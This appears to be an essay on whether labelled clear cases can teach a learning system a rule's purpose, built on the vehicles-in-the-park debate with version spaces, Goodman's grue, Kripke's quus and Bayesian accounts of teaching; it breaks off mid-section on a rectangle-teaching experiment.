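# Whether Labelled Clear Cases Teach a Learning System the Purpose of a Rule

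## The park rule, the truck on a pedestal and the question for a learning system

A developer can teach a rule to an artificial intelligence (AI) system by collecting cases that plainly comply with the rule and cases that plainly violate it. The developer labels each case with the correct verdict and adjusts the system until its verdicts match the labels. This method is convenient because it doesn't require anyone to write down the rule's purpose, which is often hard to put into words. But the system's verdicts could match either because it has learned the purpose or because it has learned something else that gives the same verdicts on those examples.

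Legal philosophers have long argued over a closely related problem that involves human judges instead of machines. Their standard example is a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. A rule's purpose, as the term is used here, is what the rule exists to achieve or prevent. The park rule might exist to protect visitors from injury or to keep the park quiet. Someone who knows the purpose can decide a case that no one foresaw.

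### A settled core and a doubtful fringe

The Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the park rule in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) to answer the American legal realists, a loose group of writers of the 1930s who studied how courts actually decide disputes. Sometimes they went as far as doubting that rules control those decisions at all.

An ordinary car plainly falls under the ban, but bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes are less certain. Hart argued that people could not communicate with general words unless a word such as "vehicle" had some standard instance that nobody doubts. He called this the core of settled meaning, and the surrounding debatable cases the penumbra. A penumbral case shares some features with the standard one and lacks others, and logic alone cannot settle it. Someone has to take responsibility for a decision, because facts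 do not arrive "neatly labeled, creased, and folded".

Hart thought a sensible judge decides penumbral cases by considering social aims. But he resisted counting those aims as part of the rule, because then every case, even that of the ordinary car, would stay open to reconsideration on policy grounds. In his view, a rule must settle some cases before others can be borderline.

Hart also described a mistake that resembles the way a badly trained classifier fails. A judge picks out three features of a standard vehicle: it normally runs on land, it can carry a person, and it can propel itself. The judge then treats these three features as necessary and sufficient in every context. Ordinary cars pass this test, but so does an electric toy car, so the judge must keep the toy out of the park while allowing bicycles and aeroplanes in. Hart called the choice of features arbitrary. The standard vehicle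 has many other features, and nothing about it justifies preferring these three.

### The truck on a pedestal

Lon Fuller (1958) replied in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review* with *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*. He imagined that some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other citizens think it an eyesore and appeal to the ban on vehicles. Does the truck belong to the core or to the penumbra? A working truck is a standard example of a vehicle, yet it is hard to be as certain that the ban covers it as that the ban covers a car driving across the grass.

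Fuller wanted to explain why the car had seemed such an easy case, and he did not say whether the rule bans the memorial. A noisy car must stay out whether the rule exists to preserve quiet or to protect people on foot from injury, so a reader never has to choose between those purposes and hardly notices assuming one. The truck on its pedestal makes no noise and injures no one, so the reader has to state the rule's purpose to decide whether the rule bans it.

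If this is right, plain cases may not be enough to teach the purpose of a rule. A case that looks plain because every likely purpose of the rule gives the same result cannot help a learner tell those purposes apart, so many purposes may still fit a set made up entirely of such cases. Fuller was not writing about teaching and did not draw this conclusion.

Fuller makes the same point with a statute that fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. The police bring in two men. One is a passenger who was sitting upright and gently snoring at three in the morning while he waited for a delayed train. The other had settled down with a blanket and pillow, but they arrested him before he fell asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fines the man with the blanket and frees the passenger has betrayed the law, and he clearly thought not.

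He then offered an unfinished sentence requiring people to report all "improvements" promptly to an unnamed recipient. The word means the recovery of patients if the recipient is the head nurse, and building work if it is the town planning authority. Readers work out the meaning by asking "What can this rule be for?", which they can answer only because they already know something about hospitals and planning offices.

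Fuller also saw that this style of reading could go too far. Suppose a statute bans the sale of absinthe. A judge might reason that the statute's purpose is to promote health, that everyone knows absinthe is wholesome, and that the statute therefore requires its general sale. Fuller's safeguard was what he called the structure of a rule, meaning roughly how its parts fit together with each other and with neighbouring rules. A judge may be creative within that structure but may not go beyond it. Fuller conceded that the limits of the structure can themselves be unclear.

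### What the wording does by itself

Fifty years later, the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008) that the memorial example undercuts part of the argument it was meant to support. The truck is troubling only because it is a vehicle. If the veterans had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought to cite the ban. The word "vehicle" must therefore have some meaning before anyone asks about the rule's purpose, or there would be no conflict to notice.

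Schauer supported this by pointing out that people understand sentences they have never heard, from strangers, on unfamiliar subjects. As an English-speaking lawyer, he could follow more of a New Zealand statute on corporate insolvency, a subject he said he knew nothing about, than of a French code provision on free expression, a subject he knew a good deal about. Context adds to a reader's understanding, sometimes a great deal, but it cannot supply all of it.

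If a rule's wording has a meaning of its own, following it can give a foolish result. Schauer thought that a legal system should sometimes accept that result, because the alternative may be to let judges, bureaucrats and police officers rewrite a rule whenever they believe, perhaps mistakenly, that they can improve it.

This position rests on the account of rules in Schauer's earlier book, *Playing by the Rules*. DeCew, who reviewed the book, explains that Schauer treats rules as generalisations that fit their justifications imperfectly. A drinking age of 21, for example, fails to cover some older people who cannot use alcohol responsibly. A generalisation becomes a rule when people entrench it, which means that they let it control their decisions even where it conflicts with the reason behind it. Without entrenchment, little of the rule is left. A gatekeeper who asks whether each arrival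 would endanger or disturb anyone is applying the purpose directly, and the sign at the gate is then only advice. Schauer reminds his readers of the family who drive up in a pickup truck with a picnic, see the sign and turn around without asking what the rule is for.

### A case without an agreed answer

None of this settles whether the memorial should be allowed in the park, and Hart might well have allowed it. According to Schauer, Hart later wrote that rules are always open to exceptions that nobody can list in advance, and in 1983 he conceded that a legal system could draw the line between core and penumbra by purpose or intention instead of by language. Schauer declined to say which side was right, partly because courts sometimes follow a rule's words and sometimes its purpose. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889) a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had killed,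 although the plain words of the statute on wills gave him the property. In *United States v. Locke* (1985) the Supreme Court held people to a filing deadline of "prior to December 31", despite the argument that Congress had obviously meant to include the last day of the year.

The legal scholar Brian Tamanaha (2008), in *Revisting Hart v. Fuller*, saw what looked like a strong consensus among theorists for Hart's view that rules have a literal core one can identify without consulting their purposes. A person can accept this view and still want the truck admitted, on the ground that literal meaning should sometimes give way. People who agree that purpose should prevail can also reach different verdicts. If the rule protects safety or quiet, the memorial may stay. If it exists to keep bulky machinery from spoiling the look of the park, the citizens who complained of an eyesore have the better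 case. *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) uses this example to study ordinary people's intuitions about rules.

A verdict on the truck therefore helps to show which purpose, if any, the person or system relied on in reaching it. The verdict can be called a mistake only once someone has specified what the rule's author wanted, including how strictly the author wanted the wording followed when it conflicts with the purpose. An examiner who marked "admit the truck" as correct would be testing agreement with the examiner's own theory of rules.

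The truck example also has a smaller defect. Schauer pointed out that, on one reasonable understanding, a thing that cannot move is no longer a vehicle. He thought this objection weak, because English speakers naturally talk of a "disabled vehicle", but it still makes the result ambiguous, since someone who allows the memorial may be following the purpose of the rule or may just be reading "vehicle" narrowly. The example of the passenger in the railway station avoids this ambiguity, because he was asleep by any ordinary standard.

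A divergent case is one in which a rule's wording and its purpose, or two possible purposes, lead to different verdicts. A memorial-type case is a divergent case that also resembles nothing in the examples from which someone learned the rule.

### Putting the rule to a learning system

Suppose a developer wants software to do the gatekeeper's job. She writes several thousand short descriptions of things people might bring into the park and labels each one "complies" or "violates". She includes only clear cases, which competent people would label the same way without dispute, such as a delivery van on the lawn, which violates the rule, or a couple out walking, which complies. The facts in this set do come neatly labelled, because she has already decided each case, but the system receives only her labels and not her reasons.

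The learning system is usually a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers. It takes in a description of a case and puts out a probability for each label. The training procedure then computes an error, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. This error is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The procedure shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with many more batches of cases. The error depends only on the output and the label, so two networks that assign the same probabilities to the labels get the same error, even if one responds to danger and the other to the presence of an engine.

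Generalisation is how the trained system behaves on cases outside the training set. Developers commonly measure it by holding back some of the labelled cases and testing the system on those. A high score is evidence that the system has done more than memorise. But the held-back cases are drawn from the same set of clear cases, so a system could score perfectly on them and still give either verdict on the memorial.

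A developer today would probably start with a language model rather than an untrained network. Such a model has already gone through pretraining, a long first stage in which training adjusts the network to predict the next piece of text across a very large general corpus. She would then fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on her much smaller set of park cases to shape its behaviour. During pretraining, the model will have processed a great deal of writing about parks, road accidents, noise complaints and war memorials. This is something like the familiarity with hospitals and planning offices that Fuller's readers relied on, and it could help the model towards a sensible purpose for the rule in much the same way.

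The park rule's fame makes the original truck a poor test. Schauer called the rule the most famous hypothetical in the common law world, and a model with a broad pretraining corpus has very likely seen it along with decades of commentary. If such a model allows the truck memorial, it may have learned that answer more from the commentary than from the developer's labels. A newly invented case of the same type would be more informative.

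### Two meanings of "determine", and two of "acquire"

Whether clear cases determine the purpose of a rule depends on what "determine" means. In the logical sense, labelled cases determine a purpose if no other purpose gives the right verdict on all of them. This depends only on the cases and their labels, whoever or whatever is learning from them. One can show on paper that a set of cases doesn't determine a purpose by finding a rival purpose that yields all the same labels but a different verdict on some case outside the set. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

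"Determine" can also be meant causally. The question is then whether training a particular system on the labels gives it the purpose the developer intended. The answer may vary with the system's design, its pretraining and the details of the training procedure, and finding it takes experiments.

These two questions can have different answers. A newcomer to the park who sees three cars turned away and a pram let through will probably guess that the rule has to do with safety or noise. That guess may well be correct, but a policy of excluding anything with a number plate would fit the same cases equally well. Conversely, a developer might assemble a set so varied that only one purpose on her list fits it, and the system might still memorise the cases or learn a rough approximation that gets a few of them wrong. So even if someone proves that the labels leave several purposes open, it doesn't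 follow that a given model will choose badly, and the proof still holds if the model chooses well.

"Acquiring a purpose" may mean only that, in new cases, the system gives the verdicts that the purpose implies. Anyone can test this, but only with the cases they think to try, and Hart's judge with the three arbitrary features would pass any test that used only ordinary cars. A more demanding meaning is that the system represents the purpose internally and uses it to reach verdicts. Some of the network's internal activity would have to represent, say, danger to visitors, and the verdicts would have to depend on that activity. To check this, a researcher would need to find the activity, alter it, and see whether the verdicts change as they should.

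A learning system can represent a rule's purpose without acting on it. A language model may explain well why parks exclude cars, then judge that the rule forbids the memorial because a truck is a vehicle. The explanation is evidence that the model has information about the purpose, but only weak evidence about what produces its verdicts.

For a park gate, matching verdicts might be enough. Whether those verdicts come from the rule's purpose matters more when the system will meet cases that nobody thought to test, because a system that decides by the purpose gives some reason to expect reasonable behaviour there. Even then, the purpose might be the wrong one. Hart observed that intelligent, purposive decisions can serve evil aims, and gave the example of courts under the Nazi regime that chose sentences to terrorise the public. A learning system could likewise acquire a real purpose that its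 developer never intended, and apply it consistently to every new arrival at the gate.

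## Why clear cases alone fit many purposes

A short proof shows that if every case in the developer's set is easy for the same reason as Fuller's noisy car, the labels cannot single out her purpose, no matter how many cases she adds.

### The argument and its proof

A candidate purpose is any purpose that yields the right label on every case in the training set. Suppose there are several candidates, including the purpose the developer has in mind, and she adds a case on which they all yield the same label. She labels the case according to her own purpose, so the other candidates also yield the right label, and all of them remain candidates. This is true however many such cases she adds.

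Let H be a set of purposes, where each purpose h gives a verdict h(x) on every case x, and let h* in H be the developer's purpose. Her training set consists of the cases x₁, …, xₙ with the labels h*(x₁), …, h*(xₙ). For any n, if h(xᵢ) = h*(xᵢ) for every h in H and every case in the set, then every h in H fits the whole set.

The proof also shows that a case's label rules out a rival purpose only if the rival gives a different verdict on that case. The label follows the developer's purpose, so the two purposes must disagree about the case, which makes it a divergent case. If a rival disagrees with the developer's purpose about the memorial but agrees with it about every case in the training set, the labels will not rule it out.

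The argument assumes that she labels correctly. If she marks a delivery van on the lawn as complying, she contradicts every candidate purpose and has none left.

Hart described two cases that are clear in this way, although he was making a different point. In "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considered a law that requires an industry to charge only a "fair rate". A rate might be so high that it holds the public to ransom for a vital service, or so low that nobody has a reason to run the business. Hart wrote that both "would defeat any possible aim" of regulating rates. He added that such extremes are unlikely in practice and that the difficult real cases lie between them. An official who had seen only the two extremes would know what all the possible aims have in common, but not whether the law was meant more to help poor customers or to encourage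 new investment.

### The version space

Computer scientists call the set of hypotheses consistent with the data a version space. In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) described a method of learning rules that keeps a set of possible rules and eliminates any that conflict with a new training case. He discussed it in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy, the study of substances through the spectra they produce.

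A hypothesis is a rule that assigns a label to every possible case. The version space is the set of all hypotheses the learner can consider that fit every labelled case. A new labelled case can shrink this set but cannot enlarge it. If all the remaining hypotheses assign the same label to an unlabelled case, that label is correct as long as the correct rule is one of them. If they assign different labels, deciding the case requires something beyond the labelled cases.

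### Fifty-seven rules for one park

A simplified version of the park example makes it possible to count the purposes that fit the clear cases. Five yes-or-no questions describe each arrival: do people call it a vehicle, is it noisy, is it dangerous, does it give off fumes, and does it take up ground? With the answers written in that order, 1 for yes and 0 for no, a delivery van driving over the lawn is 11111, a clear violation. A couple out walking is 00000, a clear case of compliance, if we ignore the little ground they take up. The truck on its pedestal is 10001, because people call it a vehicle and it takes up ground, but it is silent, harmless and free of fumes.

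If only very simple rules are allowed, each rule picks at least one of the five features and bans either everything that has all of the chosen features or everything that has any of them. Examples are "ban anything that is both noisy and dangerous" and "ban anything that is noisy or gives off fumes." Each rule is a crude stand-in for a purpose. There are 31 ways to choose at least one feature from five, and each gives an "all" rule and an "any" rule, for a total of 62. The two rules are the same when only one feature is chosen, so five are duplicates and 57 distinct rules remain.

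All 57 rules fit the two clear cases. Every rule bans the van, which has all the features, and allows the walkers, who have none.

Of the 57 rules, 25 ban the memorial and 32 allow it. An "all" rule bans it only if the memorial has every chosen feature. The memorial has two of the five features, vehicle and ground, so three "all" rules ban it (those that use vehicle, ground, or both). An "any" rule bans it if the memorial has at least one chosen feature. Seven of the 31 "any" rules use only the three features it lacks, so the other 24 ban it. The single-feature rules for vehicle and ground are in both counts, so the total is 3 + 24 − 2 = 25.

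The important point is that neither of these numbers is zero. They are counts of rules, not odds, and a different list of features would change them.

Suppose the developer adds ten thousand more ordinary cases, in which every bus and motorcycle is 11111 and every person strolling is 00000. The version space still contains the same 57 rules. If she holds some of these cases back as a test, all 57 rules score 100 per cent, including the 25 that would ban the memorial. The rules also disagree about cases other than the memorial. The narrowest rule bans only things that have all five features, and the broadest bans anything that has at least one. These two disagree about all thirty combinations that her labelled cases don't cover.

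The total is only 57 because the example allows so few forms of rule. If a rule could give any verdict on each of the 32 combinations of five yes/no features, there would be 2³² possible rules. The two clear cases fix two of those verdicts, which leaves 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, rules that fit. Half of them ban the memorial, since each rule that bans it can be paired with one that differs only in allowing it. Likewise, half of them ban any other combination the developer has not labelled.

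A learner that treated all these rules as equally good would therefore have no basis for judging a new combination, however many old ones it had seen. *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, a later paper by Mitchell (1980), makes the general point that a learner cannot generalise at all without some bias, meaning anything that leads it to favour one rule over another when both fit the data equally well.

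### Older forms of the problem

Philosophers knew of this difficulty well before anyone used a computer to count rules. Hart's chapter opens with two fathers who want to teach their sons how to behave in church. One says that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering. The other takes off his own hat as he goes in and says, "Look: this is the right way to behave on such occasions."

The second boy has seen a clear case of compliance, but he can't tell from it whether he must use his right hand as his father did, take the hat off slowly, put it under the seat, or keep it off once he is inside. Hart pointed out that an example can leave doubts even about matters on which the father has made up his mind. The father may know that the choice of hand is irrelevant, but he still has to use one of them to demonstrate.

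Hart thought the spoken rule still had part of the problem. In borderline cases, he wrote, a general word does little more than point to a plain case as an example, and someone must then decide whether the new case resembles it closely enough in the relevant ways. Still, the wording restricts the relevant features more firmly than an example alone does, so the boy who hears the sentence about hats at least knows that the rule concerns hats.

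Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, gave the problem its best-known form with an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before some chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations support two conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, a park rule such as "Exclude vehicles until the end of next year, and prams after that" fits every case the developer can collect this year.

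Which hypothesis looks simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Goodman used this point to answer the objection that "grue" is contrived because its definition mentions a date. Let "bleen" be the word with the two colours swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so for that person "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. The count of 57 also depended on vocabulary, since it was based on the assumption that noise and danger were single features and that "noisy before next year" was not.

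Goodman's own solution relied on what he called entrenchment, and Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, remarks that it has received surprisingly little attention. Goodman meant the record of a word's use in prediction, whereas Schauer uses the same term for a rule's hold over decisions. People have long relied on "green" for predictions and have never relied on "grue". This may be a good reason to expect green emeralds, but it comes from the history of human language, and nobody could find it by examining the emeralds more closely.

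Saul Kripke went further in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, with an example that Verheggen summarises in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. A sceptic asks why the answer to 68 + 57 should be 125 and not 5. Perhaps by "plus" the person always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has done fits both functions.

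The argument so far resembles the park example, with past sums in place of labelled cases, but the sceptic's conclusion is much stronger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the challenge is metaphysical. The sceptic grants the person a perfect memory and faultless arithmetic, and allows any fact as an answer, including facts about the person's mind. He still argues that no fact makes it true that the person meant plus. Wittgenstein had expressed the paradox by saying that "every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule".

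The proof about clear cases assumes that there is a fact about which purpose the developer has. It shows only that her labels are not enough to identify that purpose. Finding Kripke's sceptic absurd, as many readers do, is therefore no reason to doubt the 57 rules.

The solution that Kripke attributed to Wittgenstein doesn't help the developer much. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on this view people are entitled to say that someone means addition by "plus" when they observe that her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. The developer wants to know what her system will do with the first case that resembles nothing in its training set, and agreement on clear cases such as vans doesn't guarantee how it will handle that one.

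### Purposes that are not yet settled

A position between Kripke's sceptic and the proof weakens the proof's assumption that the developer's purpose gives a verdict on every possible case. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart argued that lawmakers' aims don't settle every case in advance. When they ban vehicles from the park, they have cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and they have decided that peace and quiet is worth excluding those. They haven't thought about a child's electric toy car, so they haven't decided whether to give up a little peace for the children's pleasure. Whoever decides that case when it arises chooses between the two interests and so makes the original aim more definite.

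The clear cases here leave open how much weight the council puts on pleasure. Suppose the council bans a thing when the disturbance it causes is greater than w times the pleasure it gives, where w is that weight. On an invented scale, the delivery van scores 10 for disturbance and 1 for pleasure, so the council bans it for any w below 10. The walkers score 0 and 5, so they may enter for any positive w. From the two labels, a learner can infer that w is between 0 and 10. The toy car scores 2 and 4. The council would ban it if w is below one half and admit it if w is above, and the labels fit both equally well.

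If Hart is right, the council may not have a value of w precise enough to settle the toy car case, and then no teaching method could convey one. The learner's uncertainty would, in part, accurately reflect the council's, and a system that settled on w = 0.3 would have gone beyond anything its developer had decided. That is a different failure from missing a purpose the developer did have, and a wrong verdict on one new case will not show which failure occurred.

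### Clear to whom?

The proof is valid, but a critic can fairly ask whether it describes real training sets. It covers cases that are clear because every candidate purpose implies the same answer. In practice, a developer collects cases that nobody disputes. People agree on these partly because they already share a good idea of what such rules are for, so their agreement can carry information about the purpose. Hart's account of the boy in church supports the critic. The boy attends to the hat and ignores the hand because he knows what kinds of things and purposes adults think important. Adults who label cases for a park use the same knowledge when they decide what to call obvious.

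The five features can be used to measure the size of this concession. A picnic blanket spread on the grass is coded 00001 because it takes up ground and has none of the other features. Hardly anyone would say that a ban on vehicles excludes it. A rule against anything that takes up ground would exclude it, so labelling the blanket as allowed eliminates that rule and fifteen others. The table adds one case per row to those above it, using cases that most people would probably label without argument.

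| Case added | Features | Label | Rules that still fit | Ban the memorial | Allow the memorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery van; couple walking | 11111; 00000 | violates; complies | 57 | 25 | 32 |
| Picnic blanket | 00001 | complies | 41 | 9 | 32 |
| Silent electric car on the lawn | 10101 | violates | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Child blowing a whistle | 01000 | complies | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Man smoking a pipe | 00010 | complies | 7 | 3 | 4 |
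| People practising archery | 00100 | complies | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The critic is right about a lot. Five well-chosen clear cases rule out 52 of the 57 rules, whereas ten thousand vans and strollers ruled out none. The archers are especially useful because they are dangerous, yet nobody would apply a ban on vehicles to them. This illustrates Schauer's point about the bed of poppies, that the word "vehicle" excludes some readings without any appeal to the rule's purpose. A developer who relies on clear cases should evidently look for variety rather than quantity.

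The five surviving rules still disagree about the memorial, and more cases of this sort will not resolve the disagreement. Suppose the developer labels every combination that is not a vehicle as complying and every dangerous vehicle as a violation, which covers 24 of the 32 combinations. Two of the 57 rules remain: "ban vehicles", which excludes the memorial, and "ban dangerous vehicles", which allows it. Only harmless vehicles can separate these two rules, and they are exactly the cases where the sign's wording and the purpose of safety give different answers. People argue about those cases, so they do not qualify as clear, and the developer leaves them out.

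A purpose that no one takes seriously, such as keeping picnic blankets off the grass, is easy to rule out because people will agree on a case that counts against it. When competent people take two purposes seriously, they tend to disagree about cases where those purposes give different answers. A developer who keeps only undisputed cases therefore tends to discard the ones from which her system could have learned which serious purpose she intends.

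This tendency has exceptions. If everyone who labels the cases knows that the council put up the sign after an accident and wants gatekeepers to follow its purpose, they may all admit the memorial without hesitation. The memorial is then a clear case for them, and its label rules out "ban vehicles". This is consistent with the proof, because the two remaining rules disagree about the memorial, so the candidates never all agreed on it. Labels from people who know why a rule exists can therefore be more useful to a developer than labels from people who have only read the sign, provided she asks them about the cases where that knowledge makes a difference.

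Even this much elimination depended on limiting the candidates to 57 rules. If any rule on the five features is allowed, the seven combinations in the table fix seven verdicts and leave 2²⁵ rules, about 33.6 million, exactly half of which ban the memorial. An unrestricted learner can learn only about blankets and archers from the labels on the blanket and the archers. Hart's boy does better because of what he knew before he entered the church, and machines differ in whether they have comparable knowledge.

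### Rivals that differ and rivals that do not

The count of 57 descriptions began as 62, but five were duplicates. When the list has only one feature, "ban whatever has all of these features" and "ban whatever has any of them" give the same verdict on everything, so no labelled case could separate them. Some purposes are related in the same way. One council might want to keep visitors from injury for the visitors' own sake, and another might want the same result because it believes God commands it. If the two councils would give the same verdict on every possible arrival, neither labels nor tests of the learner's verdicts can show which council it is working for. This hardly matters to someone who only needs a gatekeeper, but it could matter to someone who asks the gatekeeper for its reasons.

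Most real rival purposes can be separated by the right label, even when they look inseparable. A council that wants to prevent injuries and a council that wants to avoid paying compensation for them will agree about nearly everything that comes to the gate, but they will disagree about a dangerous vehicle whose owner has insured against every possible claim. Labelling that case would distinguish the two purposes, and the only difficulty is that nobody thinks to put such an odd case in the training set.

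Sometimes the description of the cases leaves out something the purpose depends on. A car with a dead engine, abandoned on the grass, is coded 10001, the same as the memorial truck. A council that cares about the look of the park might remove the car and keep the truck, but no rule on these five features can treat them differently, even among the billion or so unrestricted ones. The developer could add a sixth feature, whether the thing spoils the view. This would let her state more purposes, but it would also leave her more to rule out. If the van spoils the view and the walkers don't, the number of simple rules that fit her first two cases rises from 57 to 120, and with ten such features it would be 2,036.

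This matters more for a rule when the purposes that fit its clear cases often give different answers in cases that actually turn up. In his chapter, Hart thought a law against killing works well as a plain rule because very few circumstances make people revise their view of a killing, and the main exceptions, such as self-defence, are easy to describe. Two people with different theories of why killing is wrong will still agree about almost every case that reaches court. Disagreement is more likely over the duty to take reasonable care. Stopping, looking and listening before a crossing is a standard example of care, and it normally takes a driver only a few seconds. Hart's exception was a driver taking a man who is bleeding to death to the hospital. A training set of ordinary crossings would fit two purposes equally well, preventing collisions above all else and weighing them against other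 lives, but the two would give different answers about that driver.

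## How a learner's assumptions decide between the purposes that fit

A gatekeeper trained on vans and walkers must still either admit the memorial truck or turn it away. Several purposes fit every label it has seen, so something other than the labels must affect its decision. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, shows where this other factor enters.

### When the labels cancel out

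A Bayesian learner starts by giving each hypothesis h a weight P(h), called its prior. The likelihood P(d | h) is the probability of seeing the data d if h is true. The learner's weight for h after seeing the data, called the posterior, is

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′).

The sum runs over every hypothesis h′ that the learner considers, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

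Suppose the learner takes the park cases as given and scores each rule only on how well it predicts their labels. A rule that gets every label right has a likelihood of 1, and a rule that gets any label wrong has a likelihood of 0. The candidates all have a likelihood of 1, so each candidate's posterior is its prior divided by the total prior of all the candidates.

For example, a learner might start with a weight of 0.3 on a ban on noisy things, 0.3 on a ban on dangerous things and 0.1 on a ban on vehicles. The remaining 0.3 goes to rules that the labels contradict, such as a ban on people who walk. The labels eliminate those rules, and the other three weights rise in proportion, to about 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. Only the ban on vehicles excludes the memorial truck, so this learner gives a 14 per cent probability that it must stay out. A learner that started with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 on the same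 three rules would put the probability at 71 per cent after seeing the same cases, and ten thousand more vans would not change either figure.

A neural network's design, pretraining and training procedure make some of the patterns that fit the examples easier to learn than others. This has a similar effect to putting a weight beside each rule in a list, though the network contains no such list.

### When the choice of cases is evidence

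The labels cancelled because the learner took the cases as given. It could also consider why it was shown these cases and not others. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe two simple ways the cases might have been chosen. Under weak sampling, someone picks objects without regard to the concept and then labels them correctly. For example, a speaker with "cat" in mind might pick a random object in the room, such as a desk, and say it isn't a cat. Under strong sampling, the speaker picks at random from the cats.

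Weak sampling produces the same cancellation, because the chance of picking a given object is the same whatever the concept is. Strong sampling does not, because the chance depends on the concept's size. If a concept covers |h| possible cases and each is equally likely to be drawn, the probability of drawing any particular one is 1/|h|, and the probability of a particular sequence of n independent draws is (1/|h|)ⁿ. This favours smaller concepts, a preference psychologists call the size principle. The principle is part of a Bayesian model of generalisation that Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths proposed in 2001.

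The five yes-or-no features of the park example allow 32 combinations. Suppose the learner sees three violations, all 11111, and assumes they were drawn at random from everything the rule bans.

| Rule | Combinations it bans | Likelihood of the three violations |
|---|---|---|
| Bans only what has all five features | 1 | 1 |
| Bans noise | 16 | 1/4,096 |
| Bans anything with any of the five | 31 | 1/29,791 |

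The learner reasons that if the park banned everything noisy, three random draws from the banned things would probably have included a radio or a brass band, so their absence would be a coincidence.

With equal priors on all 57 simple rules, the learner starts with a 44 per cent probability that the rule bans the memorial truck. Seeing one violation lowers this to 12 per cent, a second to 1.7 per cent and a third to 0.2 per cent, so the learner lets the truck in. But after three violations it also gives only a 1.3 per cent probability that the rule bans a silent electric car driving across the lawn. If the developer wanted to protect visitors, her system has learned a rule that is far too narrow, even though it gives the right verdict on the truck.

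The learner wrongly assumed that the violations were a fair sample. The developer picked them because nobody would dispute them, and 11111 is the only combination that all 57 rules ban. She would have shown the same three violations whichever rule she had in mind. A learner that knew this would give every rule a likelihood of 1 and keep its starting probability of 44 per cent.

Adding some permitted cases to the calculation makes the fair-sample assumption look even less reliable. Suppose the learner also sees three couples out walking, all 00000, and takes them for random draws from everything the rule permits. The narrowest rule permits 31 combinations, so three identical walkers are as unlikely under that rule as three identical vans are under the broadest one. The narrowest and broadest rules now tie, with a posterior of about 26 per cent each. The probability that the rule bans the memorial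 rises from near zero to 49 per cent, even though the learner has found out nothing about memorials.

People seem to reason this way some of the time. Shafto and colleagues describe experiments by Xu and Tenenbaum in which children and adults extended an unfamiliar word more broadly to new objects after one example than after three, as the size principle predicts. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, tested the principle on judgements of how far a property extends. People followed it more often when he made strong sampling explicit than when the sampling was weak or unspecified, but they did not follow it consistently.

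So the formula does not necessarily describe what happens in a learner's head. Poth (2022), in *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation*, argues that the Bayesian account should complement explanations based on similarity instead of replacing them. A learner that copied the label of the most similar known case, without assuming anything about how the developer chose her cases, would also admit the memorial, since 10001 differs from the walkers in two features and from the van in three.

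The usual way of training a neural network on labels is closer to weak sampling, because the error has no term for how likely anyone was to pick a given case. The error therefore doesn't apply the size principle, and it doesn't directly reward the network for working out why the developer left something out.

### Learning from someone who is trying to teach

Neither weak nor strong sampling describes a good teacher, who picks the examples that will help most. A learner who knows this can draw conclusions from her choice. Shafto and colleagues express the two sides of the exchange as a pair of equations:

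P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) P(h)

In the first equation, a teacher with concept h in mind favours examples d that would lead the learner to believe h, and α measures how strongly she favours them. At zero she picks at random among the examples that fit, and as α grows she comes to pick only the best ones. The researchers set α to 1 throughout. The second equation is Bayes' rule, with the teacher's probability of choosing each example as the likelihood. Each equation depends on the result of the other, so one can solve them by starting from random sampling and applying them in turn until the probabilities stop changing.

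In a simple example, a park's rule is either "ban vehicles" or "ban dangerous vehicles", and the learner considers the two equally likely. The teacher may show it one violation, either the delivery van or the memorial truck. If the rule is "ban dangerous vehicles", she has to show the van, because the truck doesn't violate it. If the rule is "ban vehicles", she could show either. If she would choose between them at random, a learner that saw the van would give the narrower rule a probability of 2/3.

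A teacher who means "ban vehicles" can foresee this. She knows the learner would give her rule a probability of only 1/3 after seeing the van, but 1 after seeing the truck, so with α at 1 she shows the truck three times out of four. A learner who expects this treats the van as stronger evidence for the narrower rule and raises that rule's probability to 4/5. Further rounds of this reasoning raise it to 6/7 and then 8/9, approaching 1. The learner in effect reasons that if she had meant all vehicles, she would have shown it the truck.

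To test whether people teach and learn like this, Shafto and colleagues had 73 students at the University of Louisville play a game with rectangles. Eighteen of them acted as teachers first. The computer showed each teacher a rectangle on a board, and the teacher marked points inside or outside it to help someone else guess where it was. The model predicts that teachers will mark inside points near opposite corners, since two such points determine the rectangle, and outside points close to the edge, where they rule out larger rectangles.

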